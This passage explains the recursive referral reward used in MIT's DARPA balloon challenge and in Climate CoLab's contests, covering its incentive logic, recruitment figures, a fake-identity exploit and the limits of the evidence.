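Inviting another searcher can raise a person's expected reward, even though the newcomer competes for the finder's reward. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for a balloon, one of them is certain to find it, and all are equally likely to. If the finder earns $2,000 and whoever invited the finder earns $1,000, each person expects to earn $2 by finding the balloon. Inviting someone lowers that by a fraction of a cent but adds nearly $1 from the chance that the newcomer finds it. Inviting is worthwhile in this example whenever there are more than two searchers. Pickard and colleagues prove more generally that inviting all one's friends is the best choice if everyone else does the same, as long as nobody could keep half of the population from hearing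 about the search.

The balloon reward differs from a college seat because the inviter can get a share of it. If Sam invites Tess to compete for a college's only seat and she wins, he can't have half of it. The balloon reward also reached more people than the payments in the auction model, which go only to critical parents. Whoever passed the news on got a share, even if the finder could easily have heard it from somebody else.

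The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the contest and found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. The longest chain of invitations ran through 14 levels, but the 845 separate chains averaged only about five people each. Each person brought in an average of 0.8 others, so recruitment would have died out if new people had not kept joining on their own. In an earlier experiment, people who recommended a newsletter to friends brought in an average of 0.26 new subscribers, although they too could expect a reward.

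These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the MIT team didn't offer a different scheme to a second group and a nationwide race to find balloons is more exciting than a newsletter. Such searches can also fail. A later DARPA challenge called CLIQR ended in 2012 without a winner, according to a news report cited in *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), which looks back at the balloon contest.

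Like the auction model, the scheme can be cheated with fake identities. A finder who invites a fake account and reports the balloon from it gets $3,000 instead of $2,000, and with two fake accounts she gets $3,500. Pickard and colleagues found no case where this worked, but they note that the contest may have been too short for people to discover the trick.

Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, used a similar reward over a longer period and for a harder task. Climate CoLab, an MIT website, collects proposals for dealing with climate change and usually gives $10,000 for the best one. From 2014, it also paid $1,000 to the person who had invited the winner, $500 to the person before that, and so on. A contestant whose invited friend won therefore got a tenth of the friend's prize, compared with half in the balloon contest, so she had more reason not to invite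 a strong competitor.

More than 36,000 people clicked on an invitation, but only about 1,000 asked for their own link to pass on, and 351 joined the site. Current members or staff had directly invited 309 of the 351. Only 42 came through someone new to the site, and these are the people a reward for longer chains is meant to reach. Of those who joined, 16 per cent helped write a proposal, compared with 1.6 per cent of other members. This may reflect when they arrived as much as who invited them, since people who follow a link to a contest are likely to be thinking of entering it.

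Five of the 42 wrote proposals, three of these reached the finals, and one won the $10,000 in 2014. Duhaime and colleagues take this as a hint that distant recruits bring better ideas, but with only five people writing proposals, the difference from the direct recruits could easily be due to chance.
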